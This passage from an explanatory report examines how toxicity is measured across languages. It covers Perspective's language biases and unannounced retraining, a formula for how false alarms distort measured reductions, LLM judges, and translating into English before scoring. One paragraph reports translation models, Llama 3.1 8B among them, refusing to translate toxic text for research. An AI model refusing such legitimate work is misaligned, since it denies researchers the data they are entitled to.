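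The Aya team's harmless Hindi prompts scored too high, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A classifier that is poor at separating abusive from harmless Hindi could make both errors. The 2021 result predates the newer multilingual model, so it may be out of date. For Korean, *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), which describes a model built for Korean and English, found higher scores for the same content in Korean than in English.

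These biases matter most when researchers compare toxicity between languages. PTP's high-resource group includes German, and its medium-resource group includes Portuguese, Hindi and Korean. GPT-3.5-Turbo's AT differed by only 0.010 between the two groups, so scoring errors in a few languages could create or hide a gap of that size.

Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B mostly scored as more toxic in Italian than in a group of four languages that included German. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text but not Italian text, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

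### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without always announcing it, and its scores have changed a great deal. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts in February 2023, when the published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. That drop is larger than the average reduction in EMT that Neplenbroek and colleagues measured outside English after DPO.

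The updates also changed models' rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by the toxicity of their continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations when HELM had been running for only about six months. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

Comparing a base model scored in 2020 with a tuned model scored in 2024 would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of tuning. Scoring both models' continuations at the same time is much safer. Perspective has no public version number, so researchers can only record the date they scored a text. Both rescoring tests used English, so they don't show whether scores in other languages changed by the same amount.

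### How classifier errors can create a transfer gap

The relative reduction in AT stays the same if a classifier gives every text in a language half its proper score. But the error doesn't cancel out when the classifier flags harmless text as toxic.

Suppose tuning lowers the true share of toxic continuations from 50% to 10% in both English and a second language, but the classifier is worse in the second language. The true relative reduction is 80% in each language, so the true transfer ratio is 1.

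| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts it catches | 80% | 40% |
| Harmless texts it flags | 2% | 5% |
| All texts flagged before tuning | 41.0% | 22.5% |
| All texts flagged after tuning | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Measured relative reduction | 76% | 62% |

Before tuning, half the texts in the second language are toxic. The classifier catches 40% of these, or 20% of all texts, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless half, or another 2.5% of all texts. After tuning, it correctly flags 4% of all texts and wrongly flags another 4.5%. The measured transfer ratio is 0.82, which wrongly suggests a gap between the languages. The second language also seems slightly less toxic than English after tuning, though the true shares are equal.

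The general relationship is

$$
R_{\mathrm{measured}} = R_{\mathrm{true}}\left(1 - \frac{f}{m}\right)
$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags and $m$ is the share of all texts that it flags before tuning. If there are no false alarms, the measured reduction is correct even if the classifier misses most toxic text. A low catch rate does harm indirectly, because it makes $m$ smaller and so increases the effect of any false alarms.

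This formula assumes that the error rates stay the same after tuning, which may not be true. If tuning removes obvious swearing first, the toxicity that remains will be harder to detect. In the English example, if the catch rate fell from 80% to 40% after tuning, the measured reduction would rise to 86%, more than the true 80%.

False alarms also matter more for toxicity probability, because one flagged continuation is enough for a prompt to count toward it. If mistakes were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 40% of harmless sets of 25 continuations, and a 5% rate would flag 72%. Real rates can be much lower. After DPO, mGPT's toxicity probability averaged 3.9% over 17 languages, which implies an average false-alarm rate below 0.2% for its short continuations, again assuming independence.

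The false transfer gap in the example is about as large as the biggest gap in Italian for the Llama 2 and StableLM models, whose transfer ratios for AT were between 0.81 and 0.94. Classifier errors could therefore explain gaps of that size, although the known bias in German would have the opposite effect. They explain the Zephyr 7B results less convincingly, because its AT fell in the four high-resource languages but rose in Italian.

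### How output length affects the score

A longer continuation is more likely to contain something toxic. In Jain and colleagues' results, continuations averaged 96 characters for the smallest BLOOMZ model, 209 for Aya-101 and 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If every 100 characters had an independent 5% chance of containing an insult, a 96-character continuation would contain at least one about 5% of the time and a 524-character continuation about 24% of the time, even though the rate of insults per character is the same.

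Differences in length can also distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. If tuning teaches a model to reply with a one-sentence refusal, part of the reduction in toxicity comes from writing less. That may still benefit users, but it differs from learning to write several paragraphs without abuse. The Aya team recorded the length of each continuation to check how closely length and toxicity were related, and other researchers could do the same.

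The same token limit can allow different amounts of text in different languages. A model trained mostly on English often splits Hindi or Korean words into more tokens than English words, so a 20-token continuation contains less text in those languages. This affects comparisons of raw toxicity between languages more than the relative reduction from tuning within each language, because the base and tuned models usually split text in the same way.

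Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. An insult near the end of a long GPT-3.5-Turbo continuation would therefore not affect the score. PTP's English prompts are typically about three times as long as the limit, so their scores may reflect only their openings. In Chinese, the same number of characters holds much more content, because a single character can be a whole word.

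### Replies in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the language of the prompt, because a polite reply in English can make a model seem less toxic in the prompt's language. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* does the same for Korean and also gives the share of continuations that were in Korean. The main text of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* mentions no such check.

Excluding continuations in the wrong language can introduce another bias. Suppose tuning makes a model switch to English mainly when a prompt is very abusive. The remaining Korean continuations then come from milder prompts, so toxicity in Korean seems to fall even if the model writes Korean as before. Researchers could test for this by comparing the base and tuned models only on prompts that both continued in the right language. They should also report how often each model switched.

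### Language models as judges of toxicity

A language model can label text in any language it can process, including many that Perspective doesn't cover. De Wynter and colleagues tested how well this works by having ten models label the RTP-LX prompts in 28 languages. Each model received the human annotators' rating scales along with some examples.

No model agreed with the annotators as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, which was an average weighted kappa of 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at about 0.22 lower. Gemma 2B was about 0.54 lower, which is little better than chance. Every model agreed less with the annotators in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. Most of the low-resource languages were in class 3, such as Thai and Hebrew, so the drop could be larger for languages with less text.

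Larger Llama models were no better at judging toxicity than smaller ones of the same generation. Agreement differed by at most 0.01 between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Llama 3 did better than Llama 2, so improvements in training seem to have mattered more than size. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be considerably better.

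The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well but failed on microaggressions, such as asking someone "where are you really from?". They tended to choose the lowest or highest rating and skip the middle one. Toxicity scores from such a judge could fall sharply when a model stops swearing, even if its output is still prejudiced.

Raw accuracy hid much of the problem. Llama Guard matched the annotators' exact labels more often than any other language model but came close to last on weighted kappa. When most texts have the same label, a judge can reach high accuracy by repeating that label. For example, if 90% of texts were toxic, a judge that called everything toxic would be right 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0, meaning its agreement with the annotators was no better than chance.

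De Wynter and colleagues also had the models label harmless continuations written by people. Gemma 2B labeled up to 40% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard labeled almost none that way. By the formula above, Gemma's false positives would make it very poor at measuring relative reductions.

The word list that caught only 24% of RTP-LX prompts also flagged almost none of the harmless continuations. It could still give a reasonable estimate of the relative reduction if listed words and other kinds of toxicity fell at the same rate, but that is doubtful because swear words may be the easiest for training to remove. The list's advantages are that it covers every language in RTP-LX, including Swahili, and that its results don't change unless someone edits it.

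### Translating into English first

Another approach is to translate every text into English and score it with an English classifier. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) did this with ChatGPT's replies so that Perspective's uneven performance across languages would not affect the comparison.

In *Translate, then Detect* (WMT 2025), Bell, Sánchez and colleagues tested this approach in 17 languages, using social media posts and other texts that people had written and labelled. For each language, they compared the best pairing of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text.

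Translating text into English before scoring it worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had been trained on a different kind of data. This is the usual situation, because few languages have a classifier made for the texts researchers want to score. When the direct classifier had been trained on closely matching data, translation worked better in only 3 of 7 languages.

The comparison slightly favours translation because picking the best of many combinations gives it more chances to do better. But when Bell and colleagues kept the multilingual classifier fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

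Translating text into English before scoring it helped more in languages with more available text and better translation systems. It therefore helps least where classifiers that score the original text are also likely to be weak. A translator may soften an insult or miss a local expression, and Jain and colleagues note that translation can also add toxicity. If these errors are more common in Amharic than in French, they could create a false difference in toxicity between the two languages, even though the same English classifier scores both.

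Some translation models also refuse to translate toxic text, which removes the texts researchers need to count. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused, especially when translating from Thai. Further training on translation examples reduced its refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every text in a sample that people checked. However, this training sometimes made toxicity detection worse in the languages with less text.

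Bell and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. In six of the seven lower-resource languages, it was more accurate on an English translation than on the original, but a conventional English classifier did better still. They tested no other model as a judge, so the result may not apply to larger or newer ones.

Most of the study's results are AUC scores, and a good AUC does not mean that a threshold of 0.5 gives the same false-alarm rate in every language. The datasets also came from different websites and used different definitions of toxicity, so the study can compare methods within a language but not toxicity between languages.

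### What could replace Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that solves all of Perspective's problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers only seven languages, though researchers can keep a fixed copy of it to avoid unannounced changes. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it also reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it tends to flag swearing regardless of the writer's intent.

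OpenAI offers a free moderation service that sorts text into 13 categories. Its scores can still change over time, because OpenAI may replace the model behind the service while keeping the same name. Open guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let researchers write their own definition of harmful text. This helps when a study needs a particular definition, but scores are comparable only between studies that use the same model and instructions.

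For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated. Jain and colleagues considered human validation difficult because there were many continuations and annotators were likely to disagree. But researchers need only a sample to measure a classifier's errors. If people labelled about 450 harmless continuations in a language, researchers could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within roughly two percentage points, then use the formula above to correct the measured reduction.

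The sample should include continuations from both the base and the tuned model, to show whether the classifier's errors change after tuning. Three people per language have already labelled about 1,100 prompts for RTP-LX, so human labelling is feasible even in languages without a good classifier. It would not settle every disagreement about what counts as toxic, since those annotators often disagreed.
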